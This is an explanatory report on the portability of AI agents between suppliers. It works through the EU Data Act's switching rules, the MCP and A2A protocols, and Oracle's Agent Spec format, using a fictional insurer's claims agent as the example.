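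Egress fees would hardly matter for the fictional insurer's claims agent. Suppose the agent settles 50,000 claims a year and each leaves a megabyte of text. That is 50 gigabytes a year, half of what AWS and Microsoft let customers transfer out free every month. Adding 30 megabytes of photos to each claim brings the total to about 1.5 terabytes. At five cents a gigabyte, a rate the CMA uses as an example, moving all of it would cost a little over 70 dollars. The fees could be substantial for an agent that works through large video archives, but for most office work, banning them would barely change the cost of leaving.

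The cost of rebuilding is harder to predict. An instruction such as "ask for proof if the power was off for less than four hours" is ordinary English, so a successor's model can read it unchanged. Code written for one cloud's database service usually won't run on another's until a programmer changes it. In this respect, an agent definition should be easier to move than a cloud application. But if the agent's tool connections and credentials depend on one cloud's login and security services, the insurer faces the same rebuilding as any other cloud customer.

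Testing a switch may be harder with an agent than with a database. After rewriting a database query, a programmer can run the old and new versions and check that they return the same records. If two models give different results for a borderline claim, someone at the insurer has to decide which is acceptable. The insurer might therefore save months of programming but need some of that time to check decisions.

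Similarly, employees who can write a clear claims rule for one model can probably write it for another, but knowledge of one model's typical mistakes transfers less easily, as the Pentagon's users found.

The CMA's 0.1% switching rate covers only customers that moved nearly everything they had on a cloud, so it is a poor forecast for agents. An insurer that replaces its claims agent moves one application and can leave its other systems alone. Partial moves like this are probably more common than full ones because they take less work.

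That advantage shrinks if the agent is part of a larger package. Microsoft, AWS and Google all sell access to AI models alongside their other cloud services. If spending on the agent counts towards the insurer's minimum spending commitment, moving the agent elsewhere could leave the insurer short, even if every instruction and record transferred without difficulty.

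## The EU Data Act's right to switch cloud provider

Cloud customers in the EU have a statutory right to switch provider under Chapter VI of the Data Act (Regulation 2023/2854), which has applied since 12 September 2025. British customers' new exit terms come instead from promises by two companies. The EU had first encouraged the industry to write its own codes of conduct. In the recitals (the regulation's explanatory preamble, available on EUR-Lex), legislators gave the limited uptake of those codes as a reason for binding rules.

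The Act covers any provider with customers in the EU, wherever the provider is headquartered. Suppose the fictional insurer is German and wants to move its claims agent off an American supplier's platform.

### Whether agents and models are "data processing services"

Chapter VI covers "data processing services" and never mentions AI models or agents. The Act defines a data processing service as a digital service that gives customers on-demand network access to a shared pool of computing resources. The pool has to be configurable, scalable and elastic, and customers must be able to start and stop using it with little effort or contact with the provider. According to the recitals, computing resources include software and applications as well as servers. The three main kinds of service are infrastructure (rented servers, storage and networks), platforms (tools for building and running software)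 and finished software that customers use online.

An agent platform fits this definition well. The insurer configures its agent over the internet, the supplier adds capacity when claims rise after a storm, and other customers share the same machines. The service would count as platform as a service if the insurer builds its own agent there, and as software as a service if the supplier sells the agent ready-made.

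Plain access to a model through an API is probably covered, though the case is slightly harder. A provider could argue that it sells answers and doesn't give customers access to computing resources. But users of online accounting software don't touch the servers either, and the recitals expressly include software services. The provider's argument isn't absurd, though, because almost every website runs on elastic servers and legislators can hardly have meant to regulate all of them.

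A contractor that ran its own agent and sent the insurer only finished decisions would more likely be selling claims handling than computing. The insurer would then have only the exit rights it had negotiated.

Many agent suppliers rent their model from another company. They must help their own customers leave, and they have the same rights against the model's provider. The insurer has no contract with the model's provider, so it has no Chapter VI rights against that company. A private person can also be a customer, even on a free tier, so Clara may have rights under the Data Act as well as the GDPR.

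### From notice to erasure

Article 25 requires a written contract that sets out the customer's right to switch, and the provider must make it available before the customer signs. The contract can require at most two months' notice. A transition of up to 30 days follows, during which the provider must keep the service running, give reasonable assistance and warn the customer of known risks to continuity. The customer then has at least 30 more days to retrieve its data. After that, if the switch has succeeded, the provider must erase the data.

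A supplier that considers 30 days technically unfeasible must explain why within 14 working days of the request and propose another period of no more than seven months. The supplier bears the burden of proof. If the insurer gives notice on 1 February 2027 and the supplier uses all the time it is allowed, the dates are as follows.

| Stage | Ordinary switch | 30 days unfeasible |
|---|---|---|
| Last day for the supplier to ask for longer | 19 February | 19 February |
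| Notice ends | 1 April | 1 April |
| Transition ends | 1 May | 1 November |
| Earliest end of the retrieval period | 31 May | 1 December |

Many customers in the UK inquiry needed more than three months. The Act lets the customer extend the transition once, for as long as the customer considers appropriate, and states no maximum. The insurer pays the normal service fees throughout, so a long transition means paying two suppliers.

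The insurer can also switch to its own servers, which the Act calls on-premises infrastructure. If it wants its employees to handle claims again, it can therefore demand the agent's records without naming a new supplier.

Moving to a newer product from the same provider does not count as switching under Chapter VI. European customers who moved to the replacement when OpenAI retired its Assistants API in August 2026 therefore had no claim under the chapter to have their old threads converted. They would have had a better claim to an export, including the records of tool calls, if they had asked to move the threads to their own servers before the shutdown. Chapter VI also does not require a provider to keep running a service it has decided to end.

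### The end of switching charges

Since January 2024, providers have been allowed to charge customers only the costs directly linked to a switch. They may not charge for switching at all from 12 January 2027, as Nordqvist (2026) reported on 4 December in *EU cloud switching fees end in January*.

Free data transfer saves the insurer only about 70 dollars on moving its claims data. But the ban also covers the support work that the Act requires. If a supplier's engineer needs two days to prepare an export of the agent's memory, the supplier can't bill the insurer for that time, which would probably cost far more than the transfer.

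The insurer may still have to pay an agreed price for extra help it requests. If it keeps both agents permanently and divides the claims between them, either provider can charge for data sent to the other, but only at cost. Early termination penalties also remain lawful and could easily be the largest charge.

### Functional equivalence for servers, exports for software

A provider's duties depend on the kind of service it sells. An infrastructure provider must take all reasonable measures to help the customer reach "functional equivalence" after switching to a new service of the same type. This means that the new service, using the customer's own data and digital assets, provides a minimum level of functionality and "delivers a materially comparable outcome in response to the same input". The comparison covers only features that both services offer. The old provider must supply information,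 documentation, technical support and, where appropriate, tools, but it does not have to rebuild anything on its competitor's systems.

Platform and software providers have no duty to help with functional equivalence. They must offer open interfaces free of charge, with enough information for a programmer to write software that communicates with the service. They must also follow a European interoperability standard once the EU has listed one for their type of service. If the EU has listed none, they must export the customer's data on request in a "structured, commonly used and machine-readable format".

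The stronger duty therefore applies where equivalence is easiest to achieve. If the insurer rents bare servers and runs its own agent software on them, it can expect help getting that software to run on another company's servers, which is routine work. If it uses an agent platform instead, it gets a file and an interface, and the old supplier has no duty to help it find out whether the new agent pays fewer claims.

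A "materially comparable outcome in response to the same input" would be a good test for a claims agent. The insurer could run a thousand old claims through both agents and compare the payouts. But it would be unreasonable to hold the old supplier responsible for the result, since it cannot control how a competitor's model responds to an instruction. It would be more realistic to require the old supplier to help with the comparison, for example by keeping the old agent available for test runs. The supplier already has to do some of this, because the old service must keep working during the transition period.

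### What the insurer could take

The customer can take its "exportable data" and "digital assets". Exportable data are the inputs and outputs, including metadata, that the customer's use of the service has directly or indirectly generated or helped to generate. Digital assets are applications and other digital items that the customer has a right to use independently of its contract with the old provider. The recitals add configuration settings, access rights and containers (software packaged to run on another machine).

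The provider can withhold its own or a third party's intellectual property and trade secrets. The recitals also exclude data about the security of the service if exporting them would create a vulnerability. The table applies these definitions to the claims agent. Because the definitions are general, the entries are interpretations, and a court could decide some of them differently.

| Component | The insurer can probably take | The supplier can probably withhold | Unclear |
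|---|---|---|---|
| Agent definition | Instructions, settings and workflow steps that the insurer wrote | The supplier's templates and hidden instructions | Instructions that the supplier's software has rewritten |
| Tool connections | The insurer's own code and configuration | Ready-made connectors | Connectors that the supplier adapted for the insurer |
| Credentials | The list of access rights | Keys to the supplier's internal systems | Tokens that the supplier obtained on the insurer's behalf |
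| Agent memory | The notes | The software that selects and ranks them | Search indexes built from the notes |
| Session state | Messages, tool calls and results from the insurer's own systems | Passages from a licensed search service | Sealed reasoning and compacted history |
| Logs and test cases | Records of decisions; tests and their scores | Logs that would expose a security weakness | The supplier's own quality ratings of the agent's work |
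| Model | An open-weight model, if its licence lets the insurer run it elsewhere | The supplier's own model | A model trained further on the insurer's claims |

The eighth component, staff know-how, is not in digital form, so the Act does not cover it.

The Data Act covers more of an agent's memory than the GDPR's right to portability, which mostly excludes what an assistant has inferred. If the claims agent noted that a repair firm bills in two parts, that note is an output generated by the insurer's use of the service, even if nobody at the insurer told the agent about the billing. The supplier would struggle to argue that the note is its own trade secret. It could more plausibly argue this about the software that decides which notes to retrieve for a new claim.

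Sealed reasoning is the most difficult item. The insurer paid for it, and it is an output of the insurer's own session. But a provider would reply that it is a trade secret because competitors could use it to copy the model. The contract must exhaustively list the internal data that the provider exempts for this reason, and such exemptions may not "impede or delay the switching process". A provider that left reasoning off the list would have a weaker case. A provider that listed it could point out that a successor can take over the claims on time without it. The insurer would lose its agent's reasoning that a receipt might be a duplicate, but it could still switch.

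The insurer has a better argument about compacted history, because the sealed item contains the insurer's own policy records and repair bills. As with a GDPR export, a file that only the old provider can decrypt would hardly count as machine-readable. A provider could answer that the insurer already received those records and bills in plain text, as tool results, and should have kept them. The insurer never received the full text of hosted search results, but there the provider can cite the rights of the websites or search companies that own the text.

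A model trained further on the insurer's claims combines the insurer's examples with the supplier's model weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. The insurer can take the examples and use them to train another model. It is much less likely to get the weights, because they would reveal much of the supplier's own model.

The right to switch does not bring back data that the supplier has already deleted. Chapter VI does not require a provider to store sessions for longer than the contract requires, and the notice period alone can be longer than the 55 days for which Google keeps a paying customer's conversations. A conversation stored on the day of the notice could therefore be deleted before the transition begins, so the insurer should download its open claims before giving notice.

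### Custom-built agents and test versions

Article 31 relaxes the rules for custom-built services. A service qualifies if the provider built most of its main features, or developed every component, for one customer and does not offer the service at broad commercial scale in its catalogue. The provider then does not have to help with functional equivalence or follow the interoperability standards, and it may continue to charge for switching after January 2027. It must still accept two months' notice, provide an open interface and export the data.

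The insurer's agent would not normally qualify. Its instructions are unique, but the insurer wrote them on a platform that anyone can buy. A claims system that the supplier's engineers had spent six months building from scratch could qualify. Even then, the model inside it would probably be a catalogue product, and the parties might disagree about whether the model is one of the "main features". The provider has to tell the customer before they sign the contract which duties will not apply, so the insurer should at least learn the supplier's view in time to negotiate.

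Another exemption could matter more for AI. Chapter VI does not apply to a "non-production version" that a provider offers for a limited time for testing and evaluation. AI companies release many agent features as betas or previews, such as Anthropic's message threads, and customers sometimes use them for real work. A supplier that left an agent's memory feature in beta for two years while charging full price would have trouble calling it a time-limited test. But in the first few months of the beta, the insurer might have no right to export what the feature had stored.

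### Standard clauses, technical standards and enforcement

In November 2025, the law firm Clifford Chance (2025) reported that the European Commission had recently published standard clauses for cloud contracts. The Act only encourages companies to use such clauses, so the insurer would have to persuade its supplier to accept them. The insurer would still need to add wording on agent memory and session state, because general cloud terms are unlikely to settle who owns a compacted conversation.

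The procedure for technical standards is slow. The Commission can ask European standards bodies to write them, or adopt common specifications that industry has developed. It then lists the result in a central EU register, and the duty to comply applies only 12 months later. If the Commission listed a standard for agent platforms in mid-2027, the insurer could not rely on it until mid-2028. However, the Act requires these standards to address the portability of an application's instructions, metadata, behaviour and policies as well as the format of its data. A standard that really covered behaviour would help where a successor interprets the same policy differently.

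National authorities enforce the Act. In Germany, the Federal Network Agency does so under an implementing law that took effect on 30 May 2026, according to the June edition of law firm Simmons & Simmons' newsletter *Regulating Data* (2026). The German parliament had removed some breaches of information and notification duties from the list of offences that can lead to a fine. The April edition of *Regulating Data* (2026) gives examples of these breaches from the rules on connected products, and reports that other remedies, such as civil claims, remain available.

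The insurer can complain to the German agency, but the country where the supplier has its main EU establishment is responsible for the supplier. For many American technology companies that is Ireland, where the government had only published an outline of its bill by April 2026. The Act sets no EU-wide maximum fine for breaking the switching rules in Chapter VI. It refers to the GDPR's high fines for several other chapters but leaves the penalties for this one to each country.

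The Commission is also examining cloud services under the Digital Markets Act, including interoperability, prices and contract terms. Simmons & Simmons expect its final report by May 2027. The inquiry could lead to stricter duties for the largest providers, but these would probably not apply to an independent agent supplier.

### The Digital Omnibus

Two months after the Data Act began to apply, the Commission proposed to amend it. Its Digital Omnibus of 19 November 2025, a package to simplify EU digital law, would exempt two groups of services from most of Chapter VI if the customer signed the contract on or before 12 September 2025. The first is "custom-made" services, where the provider has adapted most features to a customer's needs. Taylor Wessing, a law firm, notes that this group excludes infrastructure. The second is services from small and medium-sized providers and somewhat larger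 "small mid-caps". These providers could leave such contracts unchanged until they expire, although any clause that contradicts the phase-out of switching charges would still be void.

In written replies to national governments, contained in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2026), the Commission confirmed that the new "custom-made" category is broader than the existing "custom-built" exception, since it covers standard services that a provider has heavily adapted. A draft of 15 April from the Cypriot presidency, which was then leading the governments' negotiations, widened the category further. Simmons & Simmons found that the draft dropped the Commission's condition that other customers be unable to use the adapted features without further changes.

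Few agent contracts are old enough to benefit directly from the proposed exemption, which depends on the date of the contract on which the service is based. But if the insurer signed a five-year contract for claims software in 2024 and the supplier added an agent to it in 2026, the supplier could argue that the agent is exempt until 2029.

Draft opinions for the European Parliament's legal affairs and internal market committees proposed deleting both exemptions. The legal affairs draft (European Parliament, 2026) accepts that small providers and tailored services need some relief from administrative work, but warns that broad exemptions could weaken portability and create different switching rules for different customers. Simmons & Simmons also report a concern that providers would relabel off-the-shelf services as custom-made. This seems a particular risk with agents, because almost every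 agent needs some adaptation to its customer. A supplier whose staff wrote the insurer's prompts and connected its databases could plausibly claim to have adapted most of the service.

Some governments wanted more relief for providers. Finland asked the presidency to consider a Danish proposal to simplify the whole chapter, as the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital omnibus)* (2026) records. Austria called for proportionate switching duties and rejected the compromise then under discussion, according to APA-OTS's *Österreich fordert mehr Rechtssicherheit und Innovationskraft im europäischen Datenrecht* (2026).

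In March, EU leaders asked for agreement on all pending packages of this kind by the end of 2026, but this one will miss that deadline. The governments agreed on a common position on 21 October, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against, and the Parliament expects to settle its own in February, as Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. The two sides can start negotiating only then, so the ban on switching charges will begin under the present text.

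### The providers' objections

Providers object that helping customers leave costs money, and that from January they will have to recover this cost from customers who stay. The amount per customer depends on how many leave. Suppose each departure takes €5,000 of staff time. If 0.1% of customers leave each year, as the CMA found for full switches between large cloud providers, the annual cost averages €5 per customer. If 10% leave, which is quite possible in a young market where a better model appears every few months, it averages €500. The objection is therefore more serious for a small agent supplier than for Microsoft. The Act limits the burden because providers do not have to develop new technology and can charge for help beyond their legal duties.

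Fixed-term contracts raise a different problem, because a supplier that discounts a three-year commitment loses money if the customer can leave after a few months. A recital in the Act accepts "proportionate" early termination penalties, and the articles mention such penalties without expressly permitting them. The presidency's drafts would expressly permit them in Article 31. Greenberg Traurig, another law firm, thinks this would give the penalties a firmer legal basis, but notes that the amendment doesn't settle how the penalties relate to the fees a customer would otherwise owe when a switch ends the contract.

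That gap could involve a lot of money. Suppose the insurer commits to €100,000 a year for three years, €10,000 a year less than the price without a commitment, and leaves after the first year. Compensating the supplier for the discount would cost €10,000. Paying all the remaining fees would cost €200,000, which would make leaving at least as expensive as staying and give the right to switch little practical value. The Act has no formula for a proportionate penalty, so an insurer would do well to have the figure written into the contract.

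In a joint statement in May 2026, the Business Software Alliance and other technology industry groups also warned that the Act's rules on sharing data from connected products could lead to lost know-how and safety risks. AI providers can make a similar argument about exports that would help someone copy a model or attack their systems. Under Chapter VI, a provider does not have to disclose trade secrets or compromise the security of its service, but it can't use these protections to delay a switch. Nor do they give it a good reason to withhold the notes and records that the insurer's own claims produced.

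## What the MCP and A2A protocols make portable

The Data Act requires agent platforms to offer open interfaces, and the largest cloud providers already support two open protocols for agents. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), created by Anthropic, connects an agent to tools and data. Agent2Agent (A2A), created by Google, lets agents from different companies assign each other tasks. Both are interoperability standards that define the messages running systems exchange. A customer planning to leave a platform needs to know which parts of an agent those messages can carry.

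### From a list of tools to a result

Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) describes three kinds of software: hosts, clients and servers. The host is the application that runs the agent and manages its conversation with the model. Model Context Protocol's *Understanding MCP clients* gives Claude.ai as an example. A server gives the agent access to an outside system, such as the fictional insurer's policy database. A separate client inside the host handles the connection to each server.

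Servers can offer tools, resources and prompts. Tools are actions the model can request, such as a database query. Resources are files and other data for it to read, and prompts are ready-made instructions. The insurer could publish a policy lookup as a tool, its claims manual as a resource, and its standard instructions for food-spoilage claims as a prompt.

In the freezer claim, the agent has to confirm that the power went out. Under the current specification in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), this could take five steps:

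1. The client asks the outage server for its tools. The request includes the protocol version and the features the client supports.
2. The server replies with a list. One entry has the name "find_outage", a description in plain English, and a schema that requires a postcode and a date.
3. The host shows the list to the model, which chooses this tool and fills in the postcode and date from the claim.
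4. The client sends the call. If the server needs something else, such as the user's confirmation, it answers "input required", and the client repeats the call with the answer attached.
5. The server returns the result, here a nine-hour outage, as text or structured data. If the model has put the date in the wrong format, the server returns an error message that helps it try again.

The host adds the result to the conversation, and the model continues with the claim. The outage server has received only a postcode and a date from the claim. MCP's designers wanted servers to get only the information they need, so the full conversation history stays with the host.

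Some tools have to keep information between calls. If the agent prepares a payment in one call and adds a bank account in the next, the payment server has to link the two. Since its July 2026 version, MCP has had no sessions for this. Instead, the server returns an ID for the draft payment, and the model includes that ID in later calls. The ID is ordinary text in the conversation, so a successor with the transcript could finish the same draft if it had its own permission to use the payment server and the server had not deleted the draft.

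### Connecting a second agent to the same tools

Suppose the insurer has connected its agent to six systems, and each connection took a programmer five days. Rebuilding them for a second supplier's platform would take another 30 days. If the connections are MCP servers and the new platform supports MCP, the insurer mainly has to enter six addresses, issue new credentials and test the connections. It also maintains only one set of connections while it uses both suppliers.

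MCP can make a new agent easier to test as well as to connect, because the insurer can run both agents against the same servers before it switches. A server can show different tools to different callers, depending on their permissions, so the new agent could look up real policies and outages without access to the payment tool. Employees could then compare its proposed payouts with the old agent's decisions.

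These savings depend on who runs the servers. If the insurer used the old supplier's ready-made connectors, it may lose them when the contract ends, even if the connectors use MCP.

The new model may also use the same tools differently. If a customer attaches a news report about the power cut, one model might still call the outage tool while another accepts the report. MCP can ensure that a call includes a postcode and a date, but not that the agent makes the call when it should.

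### From an agent card to a finished task

A2A covers work that one agent passes to another, for example if the insurer's claims agent sends suspicious receipts to a fraud-checking agent that another company runs.

The fraud company publishes an agent card, a file that describes its agent. Under the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, the card lists the agent's skills, its web address, the protocol versions it supports and how to log in. The company can sign the card digitally so that others can check who issued it.

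The claims agent reads the card and sends a message containing the claim and two receipts. The fraud agent creates a task, gives it an ID and sets its state to "working". One receipt is blurred, so the fraud agent changes the state to "input required" and asks for a clearer photo. The claims agent sends the photo with the same task ID. When the fraud agent finishes the check, it sets the state to "completed" and returns a report that one receipt is probably a duplicate. In A2A, such a result is called an "artifact" and is kept separate from the messages the agents exchange.

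A task can also begin as "submitted", pause at "authentication required", or end as "failed", "canceled" or "rejected". Once it has ended, it accepts no more messages.

If the fraud company raises its price, the insurer can give its claims agent a competitor's agent card. The claims agent sends the same kind of message and watches for the same states. It needs no information about the new fraud agent's model or framework.

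However, an A2A skill is defined less exactly than an MCP tool. The card describes the skill in words, with optional examples and file types, but does not have to specify the fields in the result. The old agent might have returned a fraud probability of 0.8, while its replacement returns "high risk". Both follow A2A, but software that refers every claim scored above 0.7 to an employee would need changing.

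Unfinished checks do not carry over to another company's agent. The fraud company's server issued the task IDs, so the other agent has to reject them as unknown. The insurer can let the old agent finish the checks or resubmit the claims as new tasks.

A2A helps the insurer retrieve its records before it leaves. The insurer can ask the old server for a list of the tasks it has permission to see, including their results. The records may be incomplete, because the agent determines which messages are kept in a task's history, and the server may already have deleted some finished tasks.

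MCP has a similar extension for long tool calls, which lets a server return a task ID and finish the work later. The July revision removed the method for listing these tasks, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, which now oversees both protocols. Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* advises clients to save the IDs. If only the old agent's host has them, the new agent cannot get a list of the tasks still running on an outside server.

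In both protocols, a cancellation message is only a request, so sending one does not prove that the task has stopped. A2A Protocol states that "success is not guaranteed", and Model Context Protocol requires a server only to acknowledge the request.

### What stays behind

An insurer could use MCP to replace its claims agent, or A2A to replace its fraud checker, and still lose much of what made the old agent useful.

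| What the insurer may want to keep | If it replaces an MCP host | If it replaces an A2A agent |
|---|---|---|
| Agent memory | Stays with the old host, unless the insurer stored the notes on its own server | Stays with the old agent |
| Reasoning behind a task | Stays with the host or the model provider | Missing, unless the agent explained itself in a message or report |
| Learned routines | Stay in the old host's instructions and memory | Stay with the old agent; its card lists skills, not methods |
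| Permissions granted elsewhere | The new host needs its own | The new agent needs its own |
| Quality of the work | The new model may choose tools badly | The card is the new supplier's own description |

Suppose the fraud agent has learned from employees' corrections that one supermarket prints two copies of every receipt. Its replacement doesn't know this and reports every customer of that supermarket as a possible fraudster. Every message is valid and every task ends as "completed", so the insurer doesn't discover the problem until honest customers complain.

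Permissions do not move with an agent workflow because the protocols do not carry them. A2A Protocol's *Key Concepts* explains that credentials are normally sent separately from the protocol's messages.

A2A is designed to let agents cooperate without revealing their memory, plans or tools. Competing companies would probably not connect their agents otherwise, and the insurer has no obvious right to an independent fraud company's methods. But the same rule applies to an agent that the insurer rents and has corrected for two years, so the insurer would have to secure its rights to that agent's accumulated notes by contract or law.

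Interoperability and portability differ in practice once the old supplier switches off its server. The insurer can no longer retrieve its task list from that server, but it can still use a file it downloaded earlier, provided that some other system can read it.

The insurer can reduce this problem by running its own MCP memory server. The agent would save its notes through one tool and search them through another, and a new host could use both. The server would preserve only what the agent writes to it. If the host also has a built-in memory, useful notes may end up there instead. The encrypted reasoning that some model providers return would also remain unreadable to a successor.

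### Governance, adoption and new versions

Anthropic and Google no longer control the protocols alone. In June 2025, Google gave A2A to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. That December, the Linux Foundation launched the Agentic AI Foundation with MCP among its first projects, and A2A joined it on 17 August 2026. Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) reports that the new foundation has grown from fewer than 40 members to more than 250. Its main backers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, as well as Bloomberg and Shopify.

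The Agentic AI Foundation's governing board handles strategy, budget and membership, and its technical committee approves new projects, according to Techzine. The foundation gave each of its eight Platinum members one seat on the committee. MCP's own maintainers decide what goes into its specification.

The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) argues that this arrangement protects customers from a single vendor's product decisions. The insurer does benefit, because its tool servers no longer depend on Anthropic's plans. The arrangement does less to make leaving a vendor easier, because several of its main backers sell agents and have little commercial reason to add a requirement to export their customers' data.

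MCP is already widely used. Its main software kits get nearly half a billion downloads a month, according to the release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026), but there are far fewer users than that because automated systems often download the same package repeatedly. In the same announcement, the software monitoring company Honeycomb reports that agents now make nearly 20% of its monthly interactive queries, which is better evidence of real use. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all endorsed the July version.

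More than 150 organisations support A2A. Huawei uses it to link its phone assistant, Celia, with agents inside apps, and Tencent's WeChat is among the first major apps to connect. Google's, Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud platforms can also run or call A2A agents. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference for programmers, uses the same cards, tasks and artifacts as the specification. These examples show that agents from different companies can work together. There is less evidence of how well one A2A agent can replace another, because the foundation's announcement does not name a customer that has made such a switch.

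Customers can still have to rewrite software when an open protocol changes. MCP's July version removed sessions and the opening exchange in which client and server agreed on settings. The maintainers acknowledged that this would create work for some developers, especially those who had relied on session IDs. They also promised that features they mark as outdated will keep working for at least twelve months. OpenAI gave the same notice before closing its Assistants API, but a company that updates an MCP server can use it with every host that supports the new version.

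Future changes to MCP should be easier to plan for. Model Context Protocol's *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (2026) schedules two versions a year, in March and September, and the next is due on 30 March 2027. The project is also working on a standard way to transfer files. Developers currently have to invent their own method for large files, so an insurer that sends receipt photos with its own method may have to adapt each new host to that method. The project published a draft of the standard in November and expects to finish it by the end of 2026.

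A2A reached version 1.0, its first stable version, in March 2026. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the new version renamed methods and task states. An agent can support several versions at once but must return an error if a client requests one it does not support. If the client names no version, the agent must assume 0.3. The insurer should therefore check both that a new supplier supports A2A and which versions it supports.

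### Can customers rely on open protocols alone?

When the Linux Foundation took over A2A, it said combining agents from several sources would reduce lock-in. Axios suggests that modular systems could let companies choose providers by cost, speed or other needs.

An insurer could protect itself long before it wants to leave a supplier by sending half its receipts to each of two fraud-detection companies. If one raised its price or began making mistakes, the insurer could send most of its work to the other the same day. It might not need to export the first agent's memory, because the second would already have learned from thousands of the insurer's receipts. The insurer would have to pay and supervise two suppliers, and each would learn from only half the cases. But a second supplier at the ready would have helped the Pentagon in February 2026 more than a better export format.

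However, a provider can fully support both protocols and still keep everything its agent has accumulated, because neither specification requires a host to export its memory or conversation history. MCP may even increase lock-in, since an agent that connects to more systems accumulates more of the context that makes it hard to replace.

Mazin Gilbert, the Agentic AI Foundation's executive director, told Axios that companies want "the whole stack to be open", not just one protocol. The foundation's August announcement lists projects for instructing agents, running them, connecting them to tools, controlling traffic and letting agents communicate with each other, but none for an agent's memory or session state.

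Open protocols may be nearly enough for replacing the fraud checker if it judges each receipt separately and stores nothing between receipts. The insurer would still have to test and approve the replacement, but it would leave little behind with the old one. The protocols are much less adequate for replacing a claims agent with two years of notes on its supplier's platform.

The insurer would be better off if it ran the host itself, for example with goose, the foundation's open-source software for running agents. MCP keeps the conversation history with the host, so the history would then be on the insurer's own machines.

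## Portable file formats for agents and their memory

An insurer that keeps its agent's instructions and history on its own machines still needs another system that can read them. Oracle's Open Agent Specification, or Agent Spec, is a detailed format for describing an agent as its developers wrote it. Letta's agent file and the Portable AI Memory proposal are also meant to carry what an agent has learned since it was written.

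### Agent Spec's components and flows

Developers usually build agents with a framework, a software library such as LangGraph, AutoGen or CrewAI. Each framework describes agents differently, so switching frameworks generally means rewriting the agent. *Open Agent Specification (Agent Spec)* (Amini, Benajiba et al., 2025) proposes writing a single description of the agent, in a common text format (JSON or YAML), that any framework can load through a suitable adapter.

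The description consists of components. An agent component combines a model, instructions and tools. For each tool, the file gives a name, a description, the inputs and outputs, and where the tool runs. For security, the file leaves out the tool's code, so the insurer would have to move its payout calculator separately.

A flow describes work with a fixed order of steps. It has nodes, such as a call to a model or a choice between branches, and two kinds of connection between them. Control connections determine which node runs next, and data connections determine which node's output becomes another node's input. Separating the two makes loops and branches unambiguous. For example, if two nodes can both supply a photo of a receipt, the photo from the node that ran last replaces the earlier one.

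The paper's sample flow passes a request to a model and returns the answer. Adapted to the claims agent and written in shorthand, it looks like this:

```
Flow: "Check a claim for gaps"
  nodes:
    start      input:  claim
    check      model:  (name and address of the model)
               prompt: "List what is missing from this claim: {{claim}}"
               output: gaps
    end        output: gaps
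  control connections:
    start -> check
    check -> end
  data connections:
    start.claim -> check.claim
    check.gaps  -> end.gaps
```

Converting this flow for LangGraph takes four steps:

1. Oracle's software kit writes the flow to a JSON file and leaves out sensitive fields such as the key for the model.
2. The LangGraph adapter reads the file. Each entry has a type, which determines the kind of object the adapter creates.
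3. The loader checks the connections. The placeholder in the prompt implies that the "check" node needs an input called "claim", so the file has to list one.
4. The adapter builds the equivalent LangGraph graph and returns a program that the developer can run, once someone has supplied the missing key.

Oracle's *Agent Spec Adapters* documents an exporter that converts a LangGraph graph into an Agent Spec description, so a team that has already built its agent in LangGraph doesn't have to start again. Oracle's own framework, WayFlow, reads Agent Spec files directly.

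Amini and colleagues report no flow results for AutoGen or CrewAI, even for this three-node flow, because neither supports flows that run without an agent in charge.

### The same file in four runtimes

Amini and colleagues also tested agents without a fixed flow, which alternate between reasoning and calling tools. They loaded the same definitions into four frameworks and ran three benchmarks: 1,000 factual questions, 1,534 questions that the agent had to turn into database queries, and conversations with simulated shop customers.

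| Benchmark and model | WayFlow | LangGraph | AutoGen | CrewAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions, GPT-4.1 mini | 79.0 | 75.5 | 67.9 | 81.1 |
| Factual questions, Llama 3.3 70B | 79.2 | 77.6 | 54.9 | 82.3 |
| Database queries, GPT-4.1 | 54.1 | 53.7 | 54.1 | 54.3 |
| Shop customers, GPT-4.1, one attempt | 64.7 | 71.5 | 73.5 | 62.5 |
| Shop customers, GPT-4.1, four out of four attempts | 43.0 | 51.8 | 52.6 | 38.6 |

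The first two rows are F1 scores, which combine how often the agent answers and how often it is right. The other rows are success rates in percent.

Amini and colleagues conclude that their results confirm "consistent behavior". The results show more than successful loading, since every framework produced an agent that could do some of the work. But with the Llama model, CrewAI scored 27 points higher than AutoGen from the same definition. Amini and colleagues attribute such differences to the frameworks, which add their own text around the instructions and request tool calls in different ways. AutoGen also lacked a tool-calling method that the Llama model needed.

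The database scores are within 0.6 points of each other, but even identical scores would not prove that the agents behave identically. Two agents that each get 54.1% right could both be right on as few as 8% of the questions. The real overlap is surely far larger, because the model is the same, but it can't be calculated from the published averages. This would matter to an insurer, since two agents that approve the same number of claims may approve different ones.

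The last row shows that an agent's results vary even when it stays in one runtime. In LangGraph, the agent succeeded 71.5% of the time on a single attempt but succeeded on all four of four attempts only 51.8% of the time. Any comparison of two runtimes therefore needs repeated runs in the old one as a baseline.

### How far the ONNX comparison holds

Amini and colleagues compare Agent Spec with ONNX, a format that lets developers train a neural network in one framework and run it in another. An ONNX file normally contains the network's operations, their order and its weights. Each operation has a mathematical definition, so two programs that run the file on the same input should produce nearly the same output.

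The comparison works for the wiring of a flow. Any framework that supports the sample flow should run the three nodes in the same order and pass the claim along the same connections. Agent Spec also has conformance tests to check whether components produce consistent results in different runtimes.

It works much less well for the agent's decisions. An Agent Spec file only names a model, which the provider may later retire. Using a model with openly published weights would solve this problem, but not the larger one, which is that the same model can perform differently in different frameworks. The Llama model had the same name and settings in all four frameworks, yet its scores ranged from 54.9 to 82.3. Unlike ONNX, which fixes the calculation, Agent Spec lets each framework change the text that the model reads.

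Even so, a shared definition can save a lot of rewriting when a framework is phased out. Oracle's *Agent Spec Integrations* now marks AutoGen as deprecated, and Oracle's *Changelog* records new adapters for Microsoft Agent Framework, AutoGen's successor, and for OpenAI's agent kit. A team with an Agent Spec file can try one of the new adapters, while a team with only AutoGen code has to migrate it.

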